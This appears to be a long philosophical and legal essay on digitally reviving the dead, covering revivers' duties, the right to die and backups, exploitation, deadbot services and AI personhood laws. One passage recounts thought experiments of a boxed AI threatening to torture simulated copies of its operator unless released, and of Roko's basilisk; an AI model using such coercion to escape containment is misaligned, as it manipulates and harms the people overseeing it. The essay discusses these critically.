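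She also needs somewhere to live, an income and a chance to learn useful work. Parents can expect to stop supporting a child after twenty years or so, but the reviver has no such end date. Edith might be earning her living within five years, or might never be able to if Minerva's worry is justified. The reviver should support her for as long as she needs it, because the reviver knew about the gap before waking her.

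The reviver might offer to close the gap with the mental upgrades in Turchin's scheme. Edith should be free to refuse them without losing her income. Some might change her so much that she would no longer want to reverse them. Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state of a mind inspect a modification's effects and approve or veto it. For Edith, this would mean waking a copy of her from before the upgrade to meet the upgraded woman. Small, reversible changes would usually be kinder. If the copy vetoed a large one, the reviver would have to reverse it in a woman who might be happy with it, and would have to look after both women in the meantime.

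Companionship is harder to supply, because no reviver can promise that anyone will like Edith. Turchin remarks that a person revived alone would be lonely. Waking people from the same town and decade together would help, but there would have to be sufficient reason to revive each of them anyway. It would be wrong to wake a neighbour who had refused revival just so that Edith had someone to talk to. Nor should her daughter, who may be past ninety and may not want the role, automatically be expected to keep her company. If nobody suitable is willing to spend time with Edith, the reviver has a good reason to wait.

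She must also be free to stop being Edith. Suppose the daughter paid for the reconstruction, and after a year the woman changes her name and moves to another country. If she is someone new, she has broken no promise, because she never married Edith's husband or gave birth to Edith's child, however vividly she remembers doing both. Parents who have a son hoping he will take over the farm can be disappointed when he leaves, but they can't demand that he stay. If she is Edith, she still has ties to her daughter, but the daughter is an adult, and mothers of adult children are free to move abroad. In either case, she may refuse to talk to historians and journalists who want to hear about 1950.

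Edith's reviver is badly placed to judge whether all this is going well. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison or mistreat a digital mind on a private computer without anyone noticing, and they suggest something like a child-protection service for such minds. They also propose that minds able to assess their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they add that makers should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. Otherwise, a reviver could meet the standard by creating a miserable woman who never complains. An inspector should therefore check how Edith is living as well as ask whether she is satisfied.

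### Ending a revived life

Cryonics advocates often say that someone who dislikes the future can leave it. Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed the practice, wrote in 1964 that disappointed people could kill themselves or climb back into the freezer. Shaw also observes that even immortals could commit suicide if they grew bored. Story replies that they might not be able to. In what he calls a Trap Situation, someone's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and she lacks the capacity to end it. In an earlier essay, also titled *Cryonics*, Story (2022) imagined a revived person who cannot adjust to her surroundings and reasonably wants to die, in a society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban.

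Story suggests that even a society that isn't cruel might ban suicide in a virtual world, for paternalistic reasons that are sound for most residents but disastrous for a few revived people who are unlike the rest. He adds that suicide can be hard to carry out even when nothing prevents it, so a miserable person may stay alive without being trapped.

Permission to die would be of little use by itself to a woman who exists only on a computer, because she has no body to starve and cannot turn off the computer herself. A right to die would have to include a duty on whoever runs the computer to carry out her decision or let somebody else do so. The case for such a right is stronger for her than for most people because she never agreed to this life and, if she is Edith, had already finished one.

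The right to die needs safeguards, since a woman who has just learned that everyone she loved is dead may want to die now but feel differently a year later. The revivers should treat any pain or depression at once, offer a change of surroundings, and ask her to repeat her request after a delay. Someone independent of them should check that she understands what she is asking for, because the revivers may want to keep her alive so that they don't appear to have failed, or may want to be rid of her because she is expensive.

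The waiting period should be measured in time as she experiences it. In one of Story's examples, a company simulates minds at 10,000 times normal speed, and an unhappy resident endures 500,000 years of tedium while fifty years pass outside. At that speed, a thirty-day waiting period would feel to her like more than eight centuries.

If Edith had refused revival before she died, the waiting period could reasonably be shorter, because her wish to die is evidently more than a reaction to bad news. A newcomer has only a copy of Edith's refusal, but it is some evidence that her own request is settled. She may also want to die because she remembers griefs that were never hers. The reviver should offer to weaken those memories, but if she declines, her request still stands.

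Pausing a revived person would be a gentler form of the cryonic freezing Ettinger proposed. It suits someone who wants to try again in a century, and she could set the conditions for waking her. But if she wants her life to end, a pause only leaves that decision to whoever controls her file.

If a reviver can restart her, it is also unclear what honouring her decision to die would require. Switching her off changes little if last night's backup still exists. A well-meaning reviver might restore her from a week before she asked to die, give her a sunnier room and hope for a different answer. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of producing a woman who wanted to stay, ten attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one. That woman would sincerely say she was glad to be alive, and she wouldn't remember the earlier refusals.

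If a restarted copy is the same person, restarting her until she agrees to live overrides her refusal. If each copy is a different person, the reviver is creating a series of women who are likely to want to die, to get one who doesn't. Either way, the right to end a revived life has to include a right not to be restarted, which requires deleting her backups. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report any crime it found, and then discard its memories of everything else. Such an inspector could confirm the deletion without exposing her thoughts.

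Even then, the original letters and DNA would remain, and someone could later use them to revive her again. Burning the letters would make this harder, but they may belong to her daughter, who might treasure them. A record of the refusal could instead be kept with the letters, where anyone who wanted to use them would find it, although this would leave another trace of her even if she wanted to disappear completely.

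## How could revived people be exploited or deliberately harmed?

A refusal kept with Edith's letters protects her only if the reviver reads it and cares. A television company might revive her to star in a programme about the 1950s, which would be exploitation. If the company then threatened to switch Edith off unless her daughter kept paying, that would be coercion. Someone who had hated Edith might bring her back just to hurt her. An exploiter will usually stop once using her costs more than it earns, and a blackmailer gains nothing from a family that won't pay, but neither fact would discourage a reviver who wanted her to suffer.

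### Why a revived person is easy to exploit

A revived person could be easier to exploit than an ordinary worker. Mistreating an ordinary worker carries some risk for the employer, because she may have savings, relatives who would ask questions, or another job to go to. A revived person could wake with none of these, and if she runs on a computer, her maker can also copy, edit and restart her.

Suppose a museum wants Edith, a revived woman, to talk to visitors. It saves her mind on a morning when she is rested and cheerful, runs it for eight hours, deletes the result, and starts again the next day from the same saved state. Edith never asks for a holiday because she always believes it is her first day there. If she refuses one morning, the museum can try a different explanation the next, until it finds one that always persuades her. After a year, the museum has either taken a year's work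 from Edith and erased her memory of it or, if each restart creates a new person, ended 365 lives after one day each.

Exploitation can leave its victim better off, so the museum cannot defend itself by saying that a day of pleasant conversation is better than nothing. A man who finds a hiker dying of thirst and gives her water only in exchange for her house saves her life but still takes unfair advantage of her. The museum's conduct is worse than his, because it created the need it is exploiting. Edith doesn't owe the museum the cost of her revival either, since she never asked to be revived. Someone who had signed a contract to work off the cost would be in a different position, but only if the person revived is the same person who signed, rather than a new person working off someone else's debt.

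Anyone who exploited Edith would more likely want a real person from her time, or Edith in particular, than ordinary labour, since a civilisation that could rebuild her would presumably have machines that type and keep accounts better than she does. In one of Story's examples, future researchers have only a few well-preserved people from the twenty-first century. They study one by barbaric methods and won't let her kill herself, because she is a valuable specimen. That motive would weaken as more people were revived.

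Revived people could also be used as witnesses. A prosecutor might want Edith to describe something she saw in 1948, but her reviver may have guessed that memory. Whoever pays for the reconstruction could also have it adjusted until her testimony helped them, and she would sincerely believe what she said.

### What people already do with the dead

Present-day imitations show some of the motives a reviver might have. Divon and Pentzold (2025), in *Artificially alive*, analysed 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia in which people had used generative AI to recreate the dead. They distinguish three modes:

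- **Spectacularization:** producers restage dead stars for entertainment.
- **Sociopoliticization:** people bring back victims of violence for political or commemorative purposes, often to testify.
- **Mundanization:** ordinary people interact with dead relatives through chatbots or synthetic media.

Divon and Pentzold describe these cases as "spectral labor", in which the dead become involuntary sources of data, likeness and emotion that other people extract, circulate and sell.

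In an allAfrica article for general readers, the two researchers describe some of the more than 70 cases they collected. Whitney Houston performs other people's songs, and Queen Elizabeth II raps. A woman who was raped and murdered in Tanzania warns others not to travel alone, and another woman recounts how her husband killed her. *AI Rebirth*, a university press release published by Neuroscience News, raises the possibility that a political figure such as Charlie Kirk could address new audiences after his death, without being able to refuse.

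A collection like this shows which uses exist, but not how common each one is. "Labor" is also a metaphor here, because as far as anyone can tell the software feels nothing and nobody is working. If these videos wrong the dead, they do so as slander might. They may also wrong the audience. The New Atlantis' *The Speech of the Dead* discusses a video that attributes invented words to a dead person named Joaquin, and argues that the video's makers exploit viewers through the wounds that a death leaves. If a reconstruction were conscious, the labor would be real, and a murdered woman who had to repeat her warning every day would remember the murder.

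In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) invented three companies to explore how deadbot services could go wrong. The technology these companies would need already exists.

A woman named Bianca uploads messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years earlier, to MaNana. She can't afford the fifty-euro monthly subscription, so she chooses the free version, which carries advertisements. One evening, while she is cooking Laura's carbonara, the bot advises her to order a portion from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels that she has disrespected her grandmother, and although she can delete her account, she can't delete the bot.

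Paren't serves bereaved children. A dying mother, Anna, trains a bot to comfort her eight-year-old son, Sam. When Sam talks about her in the past tense, the bot corrects him. Later, it begins to describe an upcoming meeting in person.

A dying man named Henry secretly uses a company called Stay to make a bot of himself for his adult children, and pays for twenty years in advance. His son ignores the invitation and receives a barrage of reminders, including emails written by the bot. His daughter talks to it daily, finds it exhausting and asks Stay to switch it off. Stay refuses because its contract was with Henry.

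The harm in these stories comes from advertising, badly designed software and a prepaid contract, without anyone being cruel, and all three could still exist if real revival became possible. A conscious Laura might hate having to interrupt her granddaughter to sell dinners, unless the company edited her to enjoy it. A conscious Henry might want to leave his children alone, but his own contract would keep him running for twenty years.

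Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that companies explain the risks, admit only adults, retire bots respectfully, and obtain consent from both the person a bot imitates and the people who will talk to it. But they reject a ban on imitating relatives who never agreed, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They suggest asking customers questions instead, such as whether the dead person ever said how they would like to be remembered. This gives the dead little protection, since a customer like Bianca could answer "no" and carry on. If the revived Laura were going to be conscious, the difficulty of checking what the original Laura wanted would be a reason not to create her.

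### Offers and threats

A company that runs Edith could raise its price tenfold once her daughter has grown attached to her. Edith might tell her daughter not to pay, or she might be too afraid to.

Pressure can also begin before death. Suppose a company offers a dying man revival if he leaves it his house and agrees that his revived self will work for it. Refusing would leave him no worse off than if the company had never made the offer, so this isn't a threat. But if nobody else can revive him and he is terrified of dying, he may agree to almost anything, and his revived self will have to live with the terms.

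Other threats use a possible revival to control the living. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin describes a thought experiment about an AI locked in a secure computer. It tells its operator that it has made a million copies of him and will torture them all unless he lets it out. The operator can't be sure he isn't one of the copies. In another thought experiment, known as Roko's basilisk, a future AI punishes people who failed to help bring it into existence. Turchin knows of nobody who has given in to this blackmail.

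If a future AI revived people to torture them for not having helped it, the torture couldn't change whether they had helped. Threatening torture could benefit the AI only if people predicted it and obeyed in advance. The AI therefore has no reason to threaten someone who would never obey, although an AI that miscalculates or enjoys torture might still torture her. If the revived person would be a new person, the AI is threatening to torture somebody else who remembers her life. That would still be horrible, but she has no reason to fear it for herself.

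### Revival as punishment

In *Technological Resurrection* (2017), a post on his blog dw2, the futurist David Wood raises the possibility of a superintelligence that learns of people's secret misdeeds and inflicts a "punitive (hellish) resurrection". Some people might welcome a milder version, such as reviving a tyrant to face the trial he escaped in life.

If the revived person is the same person who died, reviving a wrongdoer to punish him has some appeal to anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer. But a fair trial requires evidence of what he did and intended, and his memories can't provide it if the reviver wrote them to fit the accusation. Death also limits most punishments, but a reviver who can restart him could keep punishing him past that limit. Even a terrible crime does a finite amount of harm, so it is hard to see how endless torment could be proportionate.

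If revived people are new people, a reviver who brings back a murderous tyrant has made an innocent man with a murderer's memories. Even if the reviver is unsure whether revived people are new, a one-in-five chance that they are means a one-in-five chance of punishing someone who has done nothing. No decent court would convict a man if it had that much doubt about whether he committed the crime.

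### A small chance of a very long bad life

The possibility of cruel revivers also matters to people deciding whether to be preserved. In *Cryonics for all?* (2020), Thau argues from a general principle of beneficence for policies that promote cryonics. She argues that autonomy also favours such policies, and that objections about cost and population are not fatal. She considers the most serious objection to be that revivers might make the preserved people suffer.

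Story raises a similar objection to the usual argument for signing up, that a dead person has nothing to lose. A person who is never revived can't end up in one of his Trap Situations, miserable and with no way out. He thinks people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are often already in one. In an earlier version of his sped-up virtual world, the company won't let a depressed woman die because her activity earns it money, and she lives through 50,000 years while 50 pass outside. Cryonics companies may promise never to do this, but Story doubts that anyone now working at them will still be alive when revival becomes possible.

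Suppose that a revived person has a 99 per cent chance of a good life lasting a hundred years and a 1 per cent chance of Story's 50,000 years. Count each good year as +1, each bad year as −1 and staying dead as 0. The expected value of being revived is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 50,000 = 99 − 500 = −401.

On these numbers, a chance of about 1 in 500 of falling into the trap is enough to cancel the value of the good life. If we ignore the cost of the bet, the chance that revival happens at all does not affect whether the bet is good. Hanson, in *We Don't Have To Die*, estimates that chance as at least 5 per cent for someone frozen today. Multiplying −401 by 5 per cent gives about −20, which is still a loss.

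Other assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Chance of the trap | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 good years or 50,000 bad ones | 1% | −401 |
| The same lives, but a rarer trap | 0.01% | +95 |
| 100 good years or 50 bad ones (counting time outside the computer) | 1% | +98.5 |
| 50,000 good years or 50,000 bad ones | 1% | +49,000 |
| The same, with each bad year 100 times as bad as a good year is good | 1% | −500 |

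The first result depends mainly on the bad life lasting five hundred times as long as the good one. A company might run an unhappy worker at high speed for profit, but a kind reviver could also give Edith 50,000 good years if she wanted them. All 50,000 years should count, not just the fifty that pass outside, because she has to live through them all. The last row may appeal to people who think no amount of ordinary happiness makes up for agony.

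Nobody knows the chance of a trap, and an expected-value calculation is too easy to manipulate. However small the chance, imagining a long enough torment can make it outweigh everything else, and imagining a longer paradise can reverse the result. Story concludes only that preservation is not clearly a good bet until we know more about how likely and how severe traps are. A reviver is in a better position than the person signing up for preservation, because the reviver controls how fast the revived mind runs and whether it can exit, but may later lose control of the computer.

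### Could kind revivers outnumber cruel ones?

Turchin's reply is that benevolent AIs could rescue a hostile AI's victims even from another universe, without ever making contact. His "salvation algorithm" would work roughly like this:

1. At midnight, a hostile AI is torturing Edith.
2. A benevolent AI creates 1,000 minds that remember her midnight, starting one second later, when the pain has stopped.
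3. The hostile AI's victim is still in agony, so 1,001 minds now remember that midnight. Turchin concludes that Edith should expect, with a probability of about 99.9 per cent, to find herself among the 1,000.
4. The benevolent AI lets any remaining distress fade and gives these minds happy lives, perhaps merging some of them later to save computation.
5. It does the same for every further moment of torture.

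A version that needs less computation makes only one new mind each second. After ten seconds, the chance of still being with the hostile AI would be 1 in 1,024. Since the benevolent AI can't identify who is suffering elsewhere, it would generate possible minds at random and rely on similar AIs in other universes to generate the rest.

The scheme works only if there are a vast number of universes and hostile AIs are rare in them. Turchin's evidence that they are rare is that most people are not in torment now. This counts against the idea that nearly everyone is in hell, but most people would also be free of torment if hostile AIs were merely uncommon. He also concedes that a hostile AI could use a whole universe's resources to torment one randomly chosen victim. If it made a million tormented copies of Edith and the benevolent AI made a thousand happy ones, her chance of relief would fall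 to about 0.1 per cent.

His premises about identity are even more doubtful. His argument requires the relieved minds to be Edith, although only their memories connect them to her. Under the new-person assumption, the benevolent AI has rescued nobody and has instead made a thousand strangers who remember another woman's torture.

Suppose the thousand happier women are all Edith. Turchin supports step 3 with a case in which a hundred copies of a man are shut in boxes that differ only in their outside color, with 99 red and one green. None of them can see the outside of his own box, so each should think it is probably red. But Edith doesn't have to guess, because at one second past midnight the one woman in agony knows that she is in agony. The existence of a thousand happier women does not relieve her pain.

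Turchin could answer that the probability describes what Edith should expect at midnight, before the minds diverge. He describes the procedure as stealing her consciousness from the place where she is suffering, which makes sense if a single consciousness moves to one of the 1,001 places. But under his own theory, there is no soul or anything else that could move, only minds that remember other minds. All 1,001 minds then have the same claim to be Edith's future, including the one in agony. Turchin admits that the scheme requires what he calls "anthropic magic", but he thinks that someone in agony could still give it a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, better than some cancer treatments offer.

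Another objection is that the scheme multiplies suffering. In Turchin's first version, the benevolent AI copied the victim's moment of agony so that she couldn't tell which copy she was. This AI would have had to create tortured minds even if no hostile AI existed. Reviewers rejected this, and Turchin changed the procedure so that the new minds begin one moment later, when they remember the pain but no longer feel it.

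The change avoids deliberately duplicating the agony, but the AI still has to give the new minds accurate memories of torture, and working those out might require a model that suffers. If no hostile AI ever existed, the memories are also false, and the AI has needlessly frightened a great many people. Any real victims of a hostile AI suffer as much as before. Turchin himself warns that a mistake in such a project could cause the suffering it is meant to prevent. He would leave the decision to an AI already proven to be superintelligent and benevolent.

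### What could protect her

Rules could prevent much of the abuse by revivers who want to make money and stay out of trouble. Whoever profits from Edith should not control her backups, her speed or her off switch. Nobody should copy, edit or restart her without her agreement, and she should start her new life without debts to her makers. The money to keep her running should be in a trust before she wakes, so that nobody can use the bill to blackmail her daughter. She also needs someone outside the company she can contact privately, and a way to end her life without the company's permission.

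Existing protections fall well short of this. A 2023 strike by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA won limits on some uses of AI in Hollywood, and *dead labour*, an essay about posthumous work, asks why other workers shouldn't have similar protection. According to Polskie Radio (2025), Hollanek still considered the industry that imitates the dead largely unregulated in November 2025.

None of these rules would restrain a reviver who rejects them and hides Edith on a private computer. Protection from such a reviver has to come before the revival, by keeping the necessary computing power away from people and AIs likely to abuse it. Turchin advises anyone who fears a hostile revival to help create a benevolent AI.

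Burning Edith's letters would stop some abusers, but it could also prevent a kind reviver from bringing her back. Turchin points out that destroying traces gives no protection against an AI that recreates every possible mind, because such an AI doesn't need them. But a blackmailer who wants money from Edith's daughter would need the letters to convince her that the woman on the screen is her mother.

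## What legal and political standing would a revived person have?

A trust in Edith's name, or a right not to be restarted, would help her only if a court accepted that she could own property and bring a case. The court would also have to deal with her 1950 death certificate.

### Did she die?

Model legislation in the United States defines death as the irreversible cessation of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. In *Cryonics, Survival, and the Irreversibility of Death*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosophers Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes explain that this poses a problem for anyone who hopes to be revived, because by this definition a person who comes back was never dead.

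Medical staff resuscitated Benjamin Schreiber, an Iowa prisoner serving a life sentence, in 2015. Four years later he argued in court that his sentence was over because he had died. The court replied that he was clearly not dead. But if a court said the same of Edith, it would follow that she had been alive in her grave for about eighty years, that her daughter had inherited nothing, and that her husband, if he remarried, was a bigamist.

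A court could avoid this by taking "irreversible" to mean irreversible by the methods available when she died. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* points out that doctors can usually judge only by current methods, and that resuscitation has already made it possible to treat some conditions once regarded as irreversible death. Buben and Stokes describe David Hershenov's simpler solution from 2003, which is to drop irreversibility from the definition of death. Under that definition, Edith died in 1950 and is alive now, and nobody else's death certificate needs changing.

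Some supporters of cryonics prefer an information-theoretic definition, under which a person is dead only when the information in her brain can no longer be recovered, even in principle. Edith is dead by that standard too, because her brain has decayed. Extending the definition to information in letters and other people's memories would be a mistake, because hardly anyone who had written a letter would count as dead, and their heirs could never safely inherit.

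That leaves a court two sensible ways to describe the woman who wakes. She is either Edith, who was dead and is now alive, or a new person, in which case Edith is still legally dead.

### The man who stayed legally dead

Courts have some experience with people who return after being declared dead. Donald Miller Jr. disappeared from his home in Arcadia, Ohio, in 1986, and a court declared him dead in 1994. In October 2013 he appeared before the judge, Allan Davis, and asked him to reverse the ruling. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ohio judge tells man he’s still legally dead* (2013), Davis agreed that Miller seemed to be in good health but refused because Ohio allowed only three years for changing a death ruling, so Miller remained legally dead.

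Miller wanted a driver's licence and his Social Security number back, according to the ABA Journal's *Man who appeared in court is legally dead, judge says*. His former wife, Robin, opposed him. She had sought the death ruling so that their two children could collect Social Security benefits, according to the International Business Times' *Judge Rules Living Ohio Man, Donald Miller, Must Remain Legally Dead*. She told reporters she objected only because she didn't want to have to pay anything back. She also said he owed about $26,000 in child support, according to the legal blog Lowering the Bar.

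The time limit protected a family that had relied on the ruling, but it did so by keeping a man who was standing in court legally dead. A rule that recognised Miller as living from the day he returned, and left earlier payments alone, would have protected the family just as well. The same rule would suit Edith if she is the original, because she could open a bank account without anyone having to undo what happened after 1950.

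It would also settle most questions about marriage. Edith's marriage ended when she died, so her husband's later marriage would remain valid. If the reviver brought him back as well, he and Edith could marry again only if they both wanted to. If a mother is revived after an aunt has adopted her six-year-old, the child needs stability more than the mother needs her old legal status. A court might leave the adoption in place and grant the mother visits.

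Debts and crimes are harder. If Edith recovers any of her old property, she should also answer for her old debts, at least up to that property's value. Otherwise people could use revival to escape their creditors. A murderer who died before his trial could presumably face one now, subject to the doubts about evidence and identity that apply to punishing any revived person. A prisoner who died serving a life sentence is in a stranger position than Schreiber, because everyone agrees that the prisoner died. The judge almost certainly never considered a second life, so without a clear law extending the sentence, a court should treat it as served.

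Miller was undeniably the man who had left, but a revived person might be more like the stranger who arrived in the French village of Artigat in the 1550s and claimed to be Martin Guerre, a peasant who had walked out years earlier. The stranger knew enough about Guerre's life to live with Guerre's wife for about three years. The real Guerre turned up during the impostor's trial. Under the new-person assumption, the woman who wakes would know more about Edith than any impostor could, and her claim to be Edith would be sincere. If her body carried Edith's DNA, a maternity test would identify her as the daughter's mother. No degree of likeness proves that she is Edith, so a court would need a rule it could apply without knowing whether she is.

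### Rules about likenesses

Most existing rules on digital imitations were written for pictures, voices and personal records, and *Beloved Afterlives* lists several. California's AB 1836 covers certain expressive uses of digital replicas of dead people, and AB 2602 restricts some contracts for replicas. China regulates the provision of synthetic media and added detailed labelling requirements in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires transparency about some synthetic content, and its data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people ways to see personal data, have it deleted and complain about its use.

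Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. People can also sue anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a person's likeness without authorisation, according to a tracker by the law firm Orrick. A 2026 Oklahoma bill would have made it a crime to distribute synthetic media of someone without written consent and with intent to harm them. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill did not get past a House committee.

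Such rules could restrict a company's use of Edith's face in an advertisement. They protect a dead person's likeness or reputation but make no provision for her return. Suppose the rights to Edith's likeness had passed to her grandson. A revived Edith might need his permission to use her own face to advertise her bakery. If she is the original, the rights should go back to her. If she is someone new, she is like an identical twin, who doesn't need her sister's permission to show her own face.

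Data protection law could produce worse results. Edith's memories of her daughter are personal data about the daughter, who might ask the reviver to delete them. A company can delete a customer's address without hurting anyone, but deleting these memories would take away much of Edith's life. The daughter should be able to stop a reviver from collecting more material about her, but once Edith is conscious, her memories need the same protection as anyone else's.

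### Would laws against AI personhood apply to her?

Laws about AI may pose a more basic problem for a revived person who runs on a computer. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI has consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, Utah and Tennessee have enacted prohibitions or exclusions. North Dakota is often listed with them, but legislators there removed the ban from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 and then stalled in the Senate. Ohio's *House Bill 469* was still in committee in April 2026.

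Under Idaho Statutes' *Personhood Status*, enacted in 2022, artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Edith's lawyer could argue that she isn't asking Idaho to grant her personhood, because she was a person long before 2022. That argument depends on the same-person assumption. It would be weaker in Utah, where government bodies may neither grant nor recognise legal personhood for AI. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) doesn't define "artificial intelligence", so the lawyer might argue that a reconstruction of a human mind isn't AI. But the statute also covers inanimate objects and defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, so Edith would have a much better case with a body of living cells than as a program.

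Tennessee's law seems to exclude Edith most clearly. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarises the version enacted in April 2026 as excluding artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person". Orrick describes the law more broadly, as also excluding AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Even on the narrower description, proving that Edith isn't an AI wouldn't be enough, because the law also excludes software programs.

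The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computational methods. Under the bill, such a system couldn't marry, own property or run a company, and state law would treat it as non-sentient for all purposes. If Edith wrote a successful memoir, the royalties would go to whoever was responsible for developing or operating her. If she injured someone, the owner or user would be liable. If a museum restarted her every morning, it could defend this in court as the use of its own equipment.

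Whether such a bill covers a revived person may depend on how it defines AI. A committee's version of the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* borrows the definition in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. Edith has objectives of her own, such as seeing her daughter, that no engineer assigned to her. But her reviver copied them from somebody else, and a hostile lawyer would argue that this makes them human-defined.

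The sponsors are reasonably concerned that companies will blame their software for accidents. Legislators could address this by making companies liable for what they build, whether or not it is a person, without declaring that no program will ever feel anything. Legal personhood doesn't generally require being human, since corporations, ships and municipalities can already have it. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, so a legislature could make Edith one by giving her some. The rival bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and duties, which would make it natural for a court to recognise her right to sue while other questions remained open.

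Legislators could easily amend the bills to exempt programs modelled on dead humans, but if the revived person is someone new, the exemption would be poorly justified, because a conscious program modelled on nobody could suffer just as much. The better test is whether a mind can feel, but several of these bills treat that question as already settled. The Regulatory Review found that none of the nine had an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and proposed that legislators add one or the other. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was pending in June 2026.

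These differences between states would matter more for Edith than for someone with a body. The company that made her could move her file to Tennessee in seconds and argue that she was no longer a person there. To protect her, a state would therefore have to control where the company may send her, as well as what it may do to her within the state.

### Who gets Edith's house?

Suppose a court has accepted that the revived woman can own property. Edith left her house to her daughter, who sold it in 1980 for $80,000. The daughter spent $50,000 of that raising her children and still has the other $30,000. The revived woman now asks for the house back.

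If the revived woman is Edith, her claim has some force. She made a will because she expected never to need the house again, and now she needs somewhere to live. But the sale was lawful and the buyer paid a fair price, so the current owner should keep the house. Edith's daughter, now in her nineties, spent $50,000 of the $80,000 raising Edith's grandchildren, and making her repay it all would put her $50,000 in debt. A court could instead order her to hand over the $30,000 she still has, which would not punish her for spending the rest. Even that would make inheritance less secure for everyone, because heirs would hesitate to spend what the dead had left them, and it would reward those who spent quickly. It seems fairer to leave the inheritance alone and count Edith's housing as part of the support the reviver already owes her.

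If the revived woman is a new person rather than Edith, she never owned the house, even if she clearly remembers choosing the curtains. She isn't Edith's heir either, unless Edith's will provided for such a successor. Her claim is against her makers, and it doesn't depend on how much Edith owned.

Both assumptions therefore lead to much the same rule, and the court can apply it without deciding whether the revived woman is Edith. An exception might be property that Edith set aside for her own revival. Suppose she put $30,000 in a trust for "myself, if anyone brings me back". Under the same-person assumption, a court should award the money to the woman who wakes. Under the new-person assumption, Edith has not been brought back, so the trust's condition is unmet. The trustees might still pay, reasoning that Edith probably meant the money for whoever woke with her memories.

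Now suppose the reviver makes two women from the same file. They have the same memories, and each asks for the $30,000. They can't both be Edith in the strict sense, because then they would be the same person, and one can be asleep while the other is awake. Some philosophers would say that neither is Edith, and others that Edith in some sense continues in both. The new-person assumption is simpler, since it treats the two women as newcomers, like twins, with equally good claims.

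If two women revived from the same file both claim $30,000 from a trust that can't pay each of them in full, $15,000 each seems fair. But suppose the trustees had paid the whole sum to one woman in January and the reviver made the second in June. If the first then had to give half to the second, anyone with access to the file could take money from her by making more copies, and with ten women each would get $3,000. A better rule would close the list of claimants on a fixed date and require whoever makes a later copy to provide for her. The same approach would stop a creditor from collecting one old debt in full from each of ten women who remember borrowing the money.

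### Votes

Copies cause even more trouble in elections. If each new copy could vote at once, a rich candidate could make a million copies of a loyal supporter the week before polling day. But making all of Edith's copies share one vote would become unfair as their lives diverged, since after twenty years two of them might belong to opposing parties. Election law would have to limit copying, or delay a copy's first vote until she had lived independently for some years.

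Revival could change who governs even if no one were copied. By a common demographic estimate, about 109 billion people have died and roughly 8 billion are alive. If all of the dead were revived, they would outnumber the people alive today by more than thirteen to one, although many of them died too young to vote.

The case for giving revived people equal citizenship begins with the ordinary reason for giving anyone the vote. Edith would have to obey the laws and pay taxes, and legislators could easily neglect her if they never needed her vote. She would be especially vulnerable because other people might control the computer she runs on. If she is the original Edith, she was a citizen in 1950 and never gave that up. If she is someone new, she is more like a child born in the country, who in many places becomes a citizen without passing any test. Whether she counts as about 130 years old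 or one day old, the voting age needn't exclude her, because it exists to keep out children and she reasons as an adult. She would know little about current politics, but a patient who wakes from a long coma can vote without passing an exam on what he missed.

However, if revived people could vote, the majorities of earlier centuries could govern people now living. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it but the dead have no power over it. Revived people would be alive, so his principle as stated would not exclude them, but his worry about past generations ruling the present would still apply. In a country that took centuries to abolish slavery and let women vote, most revived voters might oppose both reforms.

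The revived wouldn't vote as a bloc, however, because a Roman farmer, a medieval nun and Edith would disagree about nearly everything. Many would also change their minds after meeting people they had been taught to despise. Constitutional rights could protect minorities, including the living, from majorities that formed too quickly. And people have often refused others the vote for fear of how they would use it, which should make anyone cautious about repeating the argument. Still, if a town of 10,000 suddenly gained 100,000 revived residents who agreed on one thing, such as closing the mosque, these replies would be little comfort to the people who worshipped there.

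Some people would compare the revived to immigrants, whose numbers governments claim a right to limit. The comparison supports limiting how many people are revived each year, but it gives little support to denying rights to those already revived. An immigrant usually has another country to go back to, but a revived subject of Austria-Hungary doesn't. She also didn't choose to come, so a government that revived her, or allowed someone else to, can't reasonably object to her presence.

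Limiting the pace of revival could greatly reduce the risk that revived people would outvote everyone else before adapting to their new society. Suppose a country let its electorate grow by 2 per cent a year through revival, and nobody died or came of age. The revived would make up half the voters after about 35 years. At the same rate worldwide, it would take about 135 years to bring back everyone who has died. By then the earliest arrivals would have lived in the new society far longer than in the old one.

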